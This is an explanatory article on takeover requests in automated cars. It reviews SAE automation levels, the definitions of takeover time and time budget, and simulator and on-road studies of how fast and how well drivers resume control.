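# Takeover requests and safety drivers in automated driving

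## The people expected to take over from an automated car

Most cars that can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves still need someone in the driver's seat to take back the controls when the automation fails or reaches its limits. Engineers call this a takeover, and the person who does it the human fallback. Some cars alert the driver with a takeover request, while others rely on the driver to watch the road throughout and step in unprompted.

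A car at 120 km/h, an ordinary motorway speed, travels about 33 metres every second. For each second a person needs before acting, the automation has to detect the problem 33 metres earlier, in addition to the distance the car needs to brake or swerve. If the automation misses the problem, the person has to notice it, and the car travels another 33 metres for each second of delay.

### Who has to watch the road

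SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) sets out the usual scale for classifying these cars. It is the current edition of an engineering standard better known as J3016. The scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, automated driving in all conditions in which humans can drive. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here because the duty to watch the road passes from the person to the machine across these levels.

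At Level 2, the car helps with steering and speed, and the driver must supervise it continually and intervene when needed. At Level 3, the automation does all of the driving under defined conditions, including watching the road, and a human has to drive only after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction. Level 4 automation also drives under defined conditions, but safety no longer depends on a human taking over. These are summaries, and SAE International's formal definitions are in the body of its standard. In a one-page chart, SAE International (2021) tells the person in the driver's seat "You must constantly supervise" at Level 2 and "When the feature requests, you must drive" at Level 3.

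In an earlier edition, SAE International (2016) distinguished driving from coping when normal driving can no longer continue, and the line between Levels 3 and 4 rests on that distinction. A Level 3 system may drive well within its set conditions but still need a person to bring the car to safety in some cases where a part fails or those conditions end. Some systems also have a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop, for when nobody responds.

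A level describes the role that the design assigns to the person, which may differ from what the person does. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed. That person still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". Similarly, the driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to watch the road, whether or not they do so.

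### Three roles that are easy to confuse

Level 2 drivers, ordinary motorists in their own cars, are by far the most familiar group expected to take over. In China, the industry ministry put the penetration of Level 2 systems in passenger vehicles at 70.5 per cent in July 2026, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. The car may keep its lane and its distance from the car ahead for long stretches, but the driver has to watch for hazards the whole time and be ready to act at once.

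While a Level 3 feature is on, the driver has no obligation to monitor the road or supervise the system, but a licensed driver must always be available to resume driving, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a US carmakers' association. The system is responsible for finding hazards as long as it is working as designed, though people often mistakenly think the driver is there to catch whatever the sensors miss. However, *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, notes that sleeping and leaving the driver's seat are commonly considered unacceptable at Level 3.

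A safety driver's job is to sit in a test vehicle, watch it and intervene when needed. The vehicle's developers intend its system to work without a driver, at least on certain roads, but it is not yet good enough to do so. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) uses the term "in-vehicle fallback test driver". It excludes the testing of Level 1 and Level 2 features, because a human routinely does part of the driving when those are in use. It also excludes people who supervise a prototype remotely, on the grounds that too little was known about that kind of testing to give even preliminary guidance.

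A safety driver's duties can be similar to those of a Level 2 driver, or stricter. Uber's procedures in 2018 required its operators to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Yet the car changed lanes, overtook, turned and stopped at traffic lights by itself. The finished product was designed to leave the operators nothing to do, but they had to watch the prototype closely because it was still in development.

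A person's role can also change during a journey. The SAE level applies to the feature in use, so a car may offer Level 3 in a motorway jam and Level 2 once the traffic clears. A driver who wrongly believes Level 3 is still on, an error researchers call mode confusion, may not watch for hazards when Level 2 requires it.

### From the alert to steady control

A Level 3 driver on a motorway may be watching a video when the automation detects a stationary vehicle in its lane. The takeover starts with an alert, which may be visual, a sound, a vibration or a combination of these. The driver looks up from the screen to the road, puts their hands on the wheel and moves their feet to the pedals. According to the second part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), getting into this position can involve several movements, such as putting down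 a laptop, taking off a pair of glasses or sitting up from a reclined seat.

Next the driver has to work out how many lanes there are, whether the road bends, where the neighbouring vehicles are and how fast they are going, and then choose an action. If there is a car in the next lane, the driver can brake, pull out ahead of that car, or let it pass and pull out behind it. The right choice depends on the gap and the difference in speed. A driver who has not taken in the neighbouring car may decide too late or steer into it.

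The driver acts on that choice with the first deliberate press of the brake or turn of the wheel. To finish the takeover, the driver still has to bring the car under steady control by completing the manoeuvre, settling in a lane and matching the speed of the traffic. Understanding of less urgent matters may take longer. Somebody who has been reading for half an hour, for example, may still not know how close the next turning is.

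The order is only approximate, since the steps overlap. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists perception, mental processing, choice of response, return of the hands and feet, and action. This puts the return of the hands after the decision, but a startled driver may well grab the wheel before working out what is happening. The order matters for measurement because cameras and sensors can record when the eyes reach the road and the hands reach the wheel, but no instrument records when a driver understands the traffic. ISO describes this understanding, known as situation awareness, as a useful concept that is difficult to measure precisely, continuously and unobtrusively.

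### Takeover time, time budget and takeover quality

Researchers can time several points in a driver's response to a takeover request, including when the gaze first moves, when the eyes reach the road and when the hands touch the wheel. The most common measure is takeover time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) report in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that ISO 21959 defines it as the interval from the start of a takeover request until the start of manual driving.

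That definition doesn't settle when manual driving starts. It could start when the driver is physically ready, for instance with both hands back on the wheel, or when the driver first makes a conscious input to control the car. Liang and colleagues prefer the second interpretation, partly because getting the hands into place is closer to a reflex. Experimenters typically count an input as conscious when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal past 10 per cent of its travel. BSI (2023), the British standards body, similarly uses the phrase "significant intentional intervention".

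Sources differ on whether pressing a button counts as taking over. BSI counts a switch that turns the automation off as an intervention, and Zhang and colleagues accept button presses alongside steering and braking. Liang and colleagues treat pressing a button to activate manual driving as a sign of physical readiness only. A driver who presses the button, looks around and then steers could therefore have two takeover times for one event, depending on the definition. The broader definition is more convenient for comparing evidence. It counts takeover time from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the first deliberate steering, braking or button input.

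The time budget is the time available, as opposed to the time the driver uses. It runs from the same starting point until the collision, or until the car reaches the limit of what the automation can handle. Takeover time has to fit inside it with something to spare, because the first input only begins the avoiding action. For a driver who brakes to a stop behind a stationary obstacle, the minimum is

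time budget = takeover time + v / 2a

where v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration under braking. The second term is the stopping distance, v²/2a, expressed as the time the car would need to cover it without slowing.

Suppose, for illustration, that the driver takes 3 seconds to respond and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. At 120 km/h the car travels 100 metres before braking starts and about 79 metres during it, so the driver needs 179 metres, or a time budget of 5.4 seconds. At 60 km/h the same driver needs about 70 metres, or a time budget of 4.2 seconds. Steering around the obstacle may take less room if the next lane is free.

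These distances are close to the limits of sensor range. The long-range radar on Uber's test car reached up to 180 metres, although Uber limited that car to 45 mph (72 km/h). The warning distance is also shorter than the sensor's range, because the software needs time to work out what it has detected and whether it is in the way. A system that must hand over at a motorway exit can issue its request long before the car arrives, because the exit's location is known in advance. The automation can also give the driver more time by slowing the car as it issues the request.

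For ISO, takeover quality is how well the driver controls the car right after the first significant intervention, and it is a separate part of takeover performance from takeover time. Researchers judge it by how sharply the car brakes or swerves, how well it keeps to its lane, whether the driver checks the mirrors and, most plainly, whether there is a crash. Two common measures are the standard deviation of lateral position, which expresses how much the car weaves within its lane, and time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. The lowest time to collision during a manoeuvre indicates how close the car came to hitting the obstacle.

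A short takeover time doesn't guarantee a good takeover. A driver who wrenches the wheel within a second may steer into another car. One who takes two seconds longer but checks the mirror and changes lanes smoothly has done better, provided the time budget was long enough.

### Takeovers with and without a request

Many takeovers, unlike the one in the motorway example, begin without an alert. ISO separates transitions that the system initiates from those that the human initiates, and divides the human-initiated ones into optional and mandatory. In an optional takeover, the driver chooses to take control, for example by switching the automation off in a traffic jam to leave the motorway and find a faster route. In a mandatory one, the driver has to act because the automation is failing and has issued no request. ISO's example is a Level 2 car in a construction zone that follows invalid lane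 markings until the driver notices and overrides the steering. The driver must also take over when a Level 2 system does not detect an obstacle, or shuts down suddenly without an alert.

Safety drivers can also have to take over without a prompt. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The company's design relied on the operator to recognise the hazard without being alerted.

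According to ISO, a Level 2 system may stop working immediately after it issues a takeover request, whereas a Level 3 system keeps operating in a takeover mode while the driver gets ready. Stopping immediately makes sense only if the driver is already watching the road.

Without an alert, the driver has to notice the problem unaided and may never do so. Researchers also have to time the takeover from the critical event instead of the alert, which means deciding whether that event began when the obstacle came into view, when the car should have started braking, or at some other point. Drivers who never react have no takeover time, so an average over those who did react can look reassuring while leaving out the worst cases. For unprompted takeovers, the share of people who act in time is at least as informative as the number of seconds they take.

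For Level 3 drivers, the main question is therefore how soon they act when the car asks them to take over, and how well they then drive. Level 2 drivers and safety drivers have to catch what the automation misses, so the main question for them is whether they notice a problem without being alerted.

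## How many seconds drivers need after a takeover request

Drivers in experiments take a little under three seconds, on average, to brake or steer after a takeover request, but averages for particular conditions range from less than one second to almost twenty. The overall average is of little use unless we know how close the hazard was, what the driver was doing and whether the driver had practised.

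### A crash ahead at 120 km/h

An experiment by researchers at the Technical University of Munich and BMW, reported in *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), set the pattern for many that followed. In it, 32 BMW employees rode in a driving simulator that steered, braked and overtook by itself at up to 120 km/h. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless it issued a takeover request.

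During part of the ride, the drivers did a visually demanding task, half of them on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console. The task ran for 30 seconds at a time with a minute's pause in between, and a running score encouraged the drivers to concentrate.

After about 14 minutes, during one of these bouts, the vehicle in front swerved into the middle lane, revealing a crash in the driver's own lane. At the same moment, the system sounded a tone and showed an icon on the instrument panel. Half of the drivers were 5 seconds from the crash and half were 7 seconds away. They could stop or move into the empty middle lane, and the automation switched off as soon as they braked or steered.

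For comparison, 17 other BMW employees drove the same route manually, without a warning tone. Gold and colleagues excluded four drivers from each group, which left both groups small. They excluded the four manual drivers because of simulator sickness or technical problems, and the four from the automated group because eye tracking showed that the crash scene had caught their attention and changed how they reacted.

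| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Automated drivers analysed | 15 | 13 |
| Manual drivers analysed | 5 | 8 |
| First braking input, automated: mean (standard deviation) | 2.06 s (0.34 s) | 3.10 s (0.66 s) |
| First steering input, automated: mean (standard deviation) | 2.27 s (0.66 s) | 3.65 s (1.33 s) |
| Mean peak acceleration, automated | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Mean peak acceleration, manual | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

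Liang and colleagues give mean takeover times for this experiment, measured to the driver's first input of any kind, of 2.10 seconds with the shorter time budget and 2.89 seconds with the longer one. Drivers with the longer budget used about 0.8 of their two extra seconds before acting, which left them about 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

Peak acceleration measures the combined force of a driver's braking and swerving. Drivers taking over from automation had more than twice the peak acceleration of manual drivers when given 5 seconds, and about three times as much when given 7. Most of them braked, while manual drivers more often steered smoothly around the crash. Three people in the 5-second group could not cope in the time they had, and either stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

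Only a minority of drivers in either automated group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The experimenters had kept the middle lane clear, but Gold and colleagues point out that a car in the blind spot could have caused a collision in both groups. Drivers given 5 seconds also checked their mirrors and looked over their shoulders less often than those given 7.

Lack of time cannot fully explain the rough driving. Drivers using automation with the 7-second budget still had about 4.1 seconds left when they first braked or steered. Manual drivers with the 5-second budget had about 3.8 seconds left, excluding one who acted before the crash was visible, but handled the car much more gently. They had been following the traffic, whereas the drivers using automation had to work out what was happening after they looked up. The comparison can't separate the effect of automation from that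 of the visual task, and it includes only four manual drivers after the exclusion. The difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant.

### The average of 520 averages

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, because no single simulator scenario can give a general figure. Most were published in or after 2015. The experiments yielded 520 mean takeover times, each for one group of people under one set of conditions. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

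Zhang and colleagues then used three methods to look for what made the times longer or shorter. The first was to compare conditions within single experiments. If a team timed drivers holding a phone and drivers with empty hands, and changed nothing else, the phone is the likely cause of any difference. Zhang and colleagues averaged these differences, in seconds, wherever at least four studies had made the same comparison. These averages are the best evidence of cause and effect, but each rests on only 4 to 17 studies.

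The between-study analysis, which used far more of the data, correlated 18 features of the experiments, such as the participants' age and the type of alert, with the mean takeover times. Such correlations can mislead because some features tend to occur together. For example, takeovers that required a complex decision appeared to be faster than simple ones, probably because experimenters who staged complex situations also tended to make them urgent.

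A linear mixed-effects model combined the two approaches. It is a regression that estimates the effect of several features at once while allowing each study its own starting level, in case one laboratory's participants were faster than another's for reasons nobody recorded. The model predicts the natural logarithm of the mean takeover time. For a Level 3 car with an audible request, a driver doing a visual task and a crash no more than 8 seconds away, the published coefficients reduce to

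ln(takeover time) = 0.766 + 0.231 × handheld + 0.182 × traffic

where "handheld" is 1 if the driver is holding a device and "traffic" is 1 if the driver has to allow for another road user, and both are otherwise 0. With both at 0 the predicted mean is 2.15 seconds. With both at 1 it is 3.25 seconds. Effects that add up on a logarithmic scale multiply in seconds, so holding a phone costs more time in a situation that is already slow.

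The table compares the results from Zhang and colleagues' first method with those from the model. A plus sign means a longer takeover time.

| Change in conditions | Average difference within studies | Difference in the model, from 2.15 s |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget (in the model, low instead of high urgency) | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Device in the hand | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s | not estimated |
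| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Visual task, hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Takeover request, instead of none | −0.58 s | not estimated |
| Audible request, instead of visual only | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Vibrating request, instead of visual only (in the model, vibration added to sound) | −1.41 s | −0.35 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | not estimated |
| Second takeover, instead of first | −1.00 s | not estimated |

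The middle-column figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and alert type each come from five or fewer studies, so they deserve less weight than the rest.

### Hands, alerts and practice

Takeover time depends more on whether the driver's hands are occupied than on how mentally demanding the task is. All three methods linked handheld devices to slower takeovers, while listening tasks and mentally demanding tasks had no clear effect. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the movement involved. In a separate experiment, they found that moving the arms from the task to the controls took longer than perceiving the request and thinking about it.

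Gold's experiment does not fit this pattern, because it found no significant difference between holding the tablet and using the console screen. But with 28 people split between two time budgets and two screen positions, it could easily have missed an effect of half a second. The pooled result is more reliable, and it led Zhang and colleagues to recommend that drivers not use handheld devices where an urgent request is possible.

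Drivers can easily overlook a request that appears only as an icon or a light, especially when they are looking down at something else. A sound or a vibration reaches them wherever they are looking. Further refinements make little difference once the request includes a sound. Liang and colleagues list results from a 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, in which drivers who were on the phone took 2.56 seconds after a visual request, 2.11 seconds when a sound accompanied it, and 2.22 seconds when vibration was added to both.

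Practice shortens takeover times by about a second, which is a problem for the rest of the evidence because many of the recorded takeovers were not a participant's first. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people took part under more than one condition. An owner whose car rarely asks for help may get no such practice, so the first trial of an experiment, typically the slowest, is the relevant one for that owner's first emergency.

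Zhang and colleagues found no consistent difference in takeover time between older and younger drivers, even though older people have slower simple reactions and the experiments compared groups with mean ages as far apart as 20 and 70. They suggest that older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously and getting less absorbed in other tasks. Individual experiments disagree. Among those that Liang and colleagues list, Körber and colleagues (2016) saw no difference between young and old drivers, while Li and colleagues (2018) measured 3.61 seconds for younger drivers and 4.33 seconds for older ones after reading.

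### Why drivers act later when they have longer

The time budget has one of the largest effects in the table and is the easiest to misread. Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, so takeover time doesn't depend only on how fast they can react. Zhang and colleagues found a mean takeover time of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations, 3.03 seconds in moderately urgent ones and 3.95 seconds where there was little or no urgency.

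The Finnish researcher Heikki Summala distinguished between a driver's ability to brake quickly and the motivation to do so, and this distinction has also been applied to takeover requests. A driver who sees a wrecked car ahead brakes as soon as possible, but one who learns that the automated stretch of motorway ends in a minute can first finish a sentence, adjust the seat and look in the mirrors.

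Two of the experiments they cite come close to the extremes. De Winter and colleagues (2016) asked people to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and they responded in 0.87 seconds on average. Politis and colleagues (2018) gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they took over after 19.8 seconds on average, which doesn't show that they were incapable of acting sooner.

The overall mean of 2.72 seconds therefore partly reflects the situations that experimenters chose to stage. More than half of the 520 conditions were highly urgent, and the mean would have been higher with equally capable drivers if more of the conditions had been planned motorway exits.

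Takeover time is also linked to the time budget partly because the budget limits how long a recorded takeover can be. If the crash is 7 seconds away, a driver who needs 9 seconds to respond will crash first, so no 9-second takeover time is recorded. Zhang and colleagues note that the reported means leave out people who never reacted.

Urgent situations show roughly how fast people can act, but a fast takeover can be a poor one, as with Gold's 5-second drivers. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against treating a low mean takeover time as a design target in itself. They would rather engineers give drivers more time, for instance with longer-range sensors or warnings passed between cars.

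### Very short budgets, and no deadline at all

Researchers at Stanford University tried to find out how little time is too little for drivers to take over. They put 27 people, mostly students, in a simulated car that drove itself for ten minutes and then announced "Emergency, automation off". The car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) and stopped steering immediately. Depending on the group, a construction site on a bend was 2, 5 or 8 seconds ahead, with the right lane closed and oncoming traffic in the other.

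Of the nine drivers given 2 seconds to take over, three failed to stay in the open lane. One left the road, one drove into the oncoming lanes and one hit an excavator. All the drivers given 5 or 8 seconds got through the roadworks. The 8-second group felt much more comfortable than the 5-second group but did not steer measurably better. Some drivers in the 8-second group were puzzled about why the car had handed over control, because they could not yet see the roadworks.

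These drivers had no other task and most were watching the road, so the result is little evidence of how someone who is reading would respond. Liang and colleagues list 5 seconds as the time budget this experiment supports, but all nine drivers succeeding is weak evidence of safety. Nine drivers would quite often all succeed even if the true failure rate were one in ten or one in five. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the result rules out only failure rates above about 28 per cent.

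Planned handovers, such as leaving the motorway at the right exit, will be more common than emergencies if Level 3 cars become widespread, yet researchers had paid them little attention. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers read a newspaper or monitor the system in a simulator, with no hazard approaching. At 70 mph (113 km/h), the car prompted them to take or give up control every 30 to 45 seconds. They took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume driving, according to Claims Journal (2017), an insurance trade publication. Reading made them slower on the whole and their times more variable.

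A companion paper, *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017), repeated the test with 12 people in a Tesla Model S on the M40 and M42 motorways in England and compared them with the simulator drivers. The researchers told both groups to take over only when they felt it was safe. The median time to resume control was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road, and the longest times were 25.75 and 15.41 seconds.

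Real traffic may make people quicker, but the controls also differed. Simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen, while Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers also had extra training and a safety driver beside them.

A takeover time of 25 seconds shows that a driver may wait that long after a calm request, even when requests arrive every half-minute and the driver is expecting another. It doesn't show that anyone needs 25 seconds. Drivers won't necessarily respond early because the car issues its request early, so they have to know about any deadline.

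### Where later reviews disagree

More recent reviews confirm that takeover times vary widely, but they disagree with Zhang and colleagues about some of the causes. In 2025, Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis published a meta-analysis of 51 studies, summarised by NRSO, the road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens. They too found that takeover times rose with the time budget, but by only 1.8 per cent for each extra second. For a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to take over, five more seconds of budget would add about a quarter of a second.

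Their result for traffic is in the opposite direction to the earlier one. Takeover times were about 11 per cent shorter with each step from free-flowing towards heavy traffic, perhaps because drivers in dense traffic stay more attentive. The two findings may be compatible, since Zhang and colleagues asked whether another road user affected the driver's choice of manoeuvre, not how busy the road was. A car in the next lane can complicate that choice even on a quiet road.

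The disagreement about urgency is harder to explain. Sekadakis and Yannis associated urgent requests with takeover times 37 per cent longer, while Zhang and colleagues associated urgent situations with clearly shorter ones. Part of the gap may be due to the difference between an urgent-sounding alert and a nearby hazard. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods support their result, and it has a plausible explanation, so it is the better one to rely on for now. Neither set of percentages is precise enough to calculate a safe time budget.

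Individual experiments also suggest that the budget's effect depends on which budgets are compared. Liang and colleagues' 2026 review of 100 articles includes Huang and Pitts (2022), who measured nearly the same mean time with a 4-second budget (1.75 seconds) as with a 7-second budget (1.79 seconds). Wu and colleagues (2024) tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and recorded times of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, which rose at first and then levelled off. Drivers may treat anything that looks like an emergency as equally urgent and relax only when the hazard is clearly far away, but that would not explain why Gold's drivers reacted 0.8 seconds later when they had two more seconds.

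Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed budget suits everyone. They propose that the car should predict how long this particular driver will take, using signs such as where the driver is looking and whether their hands are near the wheel, and then add a buffer for the manoeuvre:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

They estimated the buffer by subtracting takeover times from the time budgets that earlier experimenters had recommended. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds, so by this estimate the driver's response takes less than a third of the recommended budget.

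The 6-second figure is a rough guide at best. In eight of the eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. If an experiment compares only 4 and 7 seconds and 7 works better, drivers might still need more than 7. Li and colleagues (2021) directly tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset limit.

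More time isn't always better. Wan and Wu (2018) tested time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds sufficient for a safe and efficient takeover. Huang and Pitts warn that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The right budget also depends on speed. According to Tanshi and Söffker (2022), 7 seconds is too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. This variation makes it difficult for regulators to set a minimum number of seconds.

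### Why the mean is the wrong figure to design for

A time budget has to work for slow drivers as well as average ones. Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side, since they can't fall below zero but some people respond very late. Zhang and colleagues point out that collision risk depends on these outliers. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, lecture slides about the same work, Martens and Zhang (2020) add that individual times could have been much longer than the means they collected.

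Gold's figures can illustrate how long the tail might be. A log-normal curve is a common choice for data of this shape, and Eriksson and colleagues describe their own takeover times as log-normal. It assumes that the logarithms of the times follow the familiar bell curve. With a mean m and a standard deviation s, the bell curve of the logarithms has

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln(m) − σ²/2

where μ is its centre and σ its spread. The steering times in the 7-second group had a mean of 3.65 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.33, which gives σ ≈ 0.353 and μ ≈ 1.232. From these one can calculate the time by which any given share of drivers would have begun to steer.

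| Share of drivers who have begun to steer | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent (the median) | about 3.4 s |
| 95 per cent | about 6.1 s |
| 99 per cent | about 7.8 s |

On this curve, about 2 in 100 drivers would not have begun to steer within 7 seconds. If the swerve itself took 2 seconds, drivers would have to begin within 5 seconds, and about 14 in 100 would be too late.

This illustration is based on 13 people and does not estimate how many drivers would crash. Some of them may have braked first, which would have given them more time to steer. The share who had not steered by 7 seconds also depends heavily on the standard deviation, and with such a small sample its true value could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.95 and 2.2 seconds. Across that range, the share would run from fewer than 1 in 200 to about 7 in 100. Only an experiment with many more participants could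 narrow this down.

If a car allowed only the mean of 3.65 seconds, about 43 in 100 drivers on the same curve would not have begun to steer in that time. Drivers would probably hurry more with so little time, but hurried drivers brake harder and check their surroundings less.

Adding a fixed margin to the mean doesn't solve the problem, because the mean and the standard deviation rose together across the pooled experiments, with a correlation of 0.82. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore also tend to widen the spread of takeover times. If Gold's curve kept its shape, a distraction that added one second to the mean would add about two seconds to the time by which 99 per cent of drivers had begun to steer.

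Researchers still treat the mean takeover time as a threshold. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, published in 2025, gives 2.72 seconds as the average and then calls it the generally accepted minimum time a driver needs to regain control safely. An average cannot be a safe minimum if many drivers take longer. The same paper reports tests of two real cars that gave only about half a second of warning before they left their lane. That is shorter than the shortest of the 520 mean takeover times, so the warning would have come too late.

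When he and Eriksson published their results, Neville Stanton said in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that designers have to accommodate the full range of response times, not just the mean or median. A manufacturer therefore has to choose what share of drivers must take over successfully, then set the time budget from the slow end of the distribution. This also requires researchers to report the distribution, and many published experiments don't. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to release the time of every individual takeover.

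### Simulators, expected requests and short drives

Only 5 of the 129 pooled experiments used a real car. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* that simulators let researchers stage risky situations that would be impossible to test on real roads. But because nobody can get hurt in a simulator, drivers may feel less at risk and respond more slowly than they would on a real motorway, which would make the simulator times too long. Zhang and colleagues consider the direction of the effects more trustworthy than the exact seconds. Holding a phone probably slows drivers' responses on the road too, even if the delay isn't exactly 1.33 seconds.

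In *Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior*, Shi and Bengler (2022) studied these effects in a real driving setting. They used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person plays the part of the automation. Such studies are still uncommon, and safety limits how dangerous the situations can be.

Other features of the experiments probably make the measured times too short. Participants know they are in an experiment about automated driving. Gold's drivers saw and heard the takeover request in a practice run a quarter of an hour before the real one. People who could anticipate a request responded about half a second sooner in the pooled data. A car owner who last heard the alert months ago may first have to work out what it means.

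Almost none of the drivers in these experiments were asleep, drunk or exhausted, although Zhang and colleagues name a sleeping driver as the sort of extreme case that causes accidents. They say their analysis can't predict how often drivers would crash or provide a general safe time budget.

The sessions are also short, a criticism De Winter, Stanton and Eisma made in 2021, according to the human factors website Visual Expert. Participants don't have time to get tired or bored, or to come to trust the system so much that they stop paying attention. A motorist who has used the same automation for a year without trouble has had time for all of that.

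## How well drivers drive after taking over, and the effect of long automated periods

Takeover time ends when the driver first presses the brake or turns the wheel, and the car may still be heading for the obstacle at that point. In simulators, steering can take up to about 40 seconds to settle after the automation switches off, and people who take over equally quickly can differ in how well they drive afterward. Drivers react later and swerve more sharply after about an hour of automation, although drowsiness and boredom may explain this better than the length of the automated period.

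### How researchers judge a takeover

There is no single score for takeover quality. Researchers combine several measures, each of which can mislead on its own.

Peak acceleration combines braking and steering, because both draw on the same tyre grip:

a = √(b² + s²)

where b is the deceleration from braking and s is the sideways acceleration from steering. Tyres on a dry road can provide roughly 8 to 10 m/s² in total, and less in the wet. A driver who is already using 7 has little grip left to correct a mistake.

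A driver who responds late and has to stop must brake hard. Braking from speed v with t seconds left before hitting a stationary obstacle requires a deceleration of at least v / 2t. At 120 km/h, that is 3.3 m/s² with 5 seconds left, 5.6 m/s² with 3 seconds and 8.3 m/s² with 2 seconds. If there is room, changing lanes is gentler. Moving a car 3.5 metres sideways in 3 seconds takes about 1.6 m/s², first towards the new lane and then the other way to straighten up. High acceleration may therefore mean that the driver acted late, or that they braked because they didn't know whether the next lane was free.

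Lane keeping has two common measures, which are easy to confuse. The standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) describes weaving. If y₁ to yₙ are the car's positions across the lane at n moments, and ȳ is their average, then

SDLP = √( Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / n )

The other measure is the average distance from the lane centre. A car that stays exactly 40 cm left of centre has an SDLP of zero but an average distance of 40 cm. Neither measure suits a takeover that requires a lane change, because the driver deliberately moves the car several metres sideways.

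The minimum time to collision covers only the obstacle ahead. A driver who brakes to a standstill may stay well clear of that obstacle but force the driver behind to brake just as hard. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, give this as one reason why a shorter takeover time isn't always better.

Mirror checks show where drivers looked but not what they took in. Crashes matter most, but experiments usually have too few of them to compare groups reliably.

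Drivers can take over quickly and still drive badly. In *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, Jarosch, Gold and colleagues from the German car industry reviewed experiments on what drivers do while the car drives itself. They concluded that visual tasks tend to affect how well people drive more than how quickly they react. In one of these experiments, Radlmayr and colleagues (2014) found no significant difference in takeover time between drivers doing a visual search task, a memory task or no task, but those doing the visual search had more collisions. This is probably because people can hurry a takeover when they have to, but hurrying beyond a certain point reduces their control over the car.

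### Equal response times, different driving

Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf of the carmaker Daimler tried to find out which part of a takeover suffers when a driver is distracted (*What determines the take-over time?*, 2015). They tracked the eyes of 89 people doing a visual task in a simulated car at up to 130 km/h. After two easy takeovers, the vehicle ahead changed lanes at the last moment, revealing a broken-down vehicle, while other traffic blocked the way around it. The automation began to brake as it issued the takeover request, which left drivers 4.9 to 6.6 seconds before a collision.

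Zeeb and her colleagues sorted the drivers into three risk groups by how they divided their gaze between the road and the task. The high-risk group reacted late and more often inappropriately, but took no longer than the others to get ready to use the controls. The researchers concluded that takeover time depends mainly on how long drivers take to understand the situation and choose an action, and less on how long they take to move their hands and feet.

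A second experiment, reported in *Is take-over time all that matters?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2016), examined how well drivers drove after taking over. It analysed 79 drivers. Eleven had no task, and the others wrote emails, read the news or watched videos on a touchscreen fixed to the centre console. After about eleven and a half minutes of automated driving at 120 km/h, the lane markings faded in a bend and the car issued a takeover request. If the driver had not switched the automation off within 4 seconds, the car did so. A gust of wind then pushed the car to the left for 10 seconds.

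Drivers took about the same time to put their hands back on the wheel, whatever they had been doing. During the gust, however, drivers who had been reading news were 28 cm from the lane centre on average and those who had been watching video were 29 cm from it, compared with 20 cm for drivers with no task. The news readers also had higher sideways acceleration, at 0.25 m/s² compared with 0.20 m/s².

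The news readers are the clearest example of drivers who reacted just as fast but controlled the car less well, because they also switched the automation off about as quickly as drivers with no task. The video watchers were slower and less accurate. More than half of them let the 4 seconds run out, compared with just over a third of all drivers. Those who acted in time took 3.02 seconds on average, compared with 1.86 seconds for drivers with no task.

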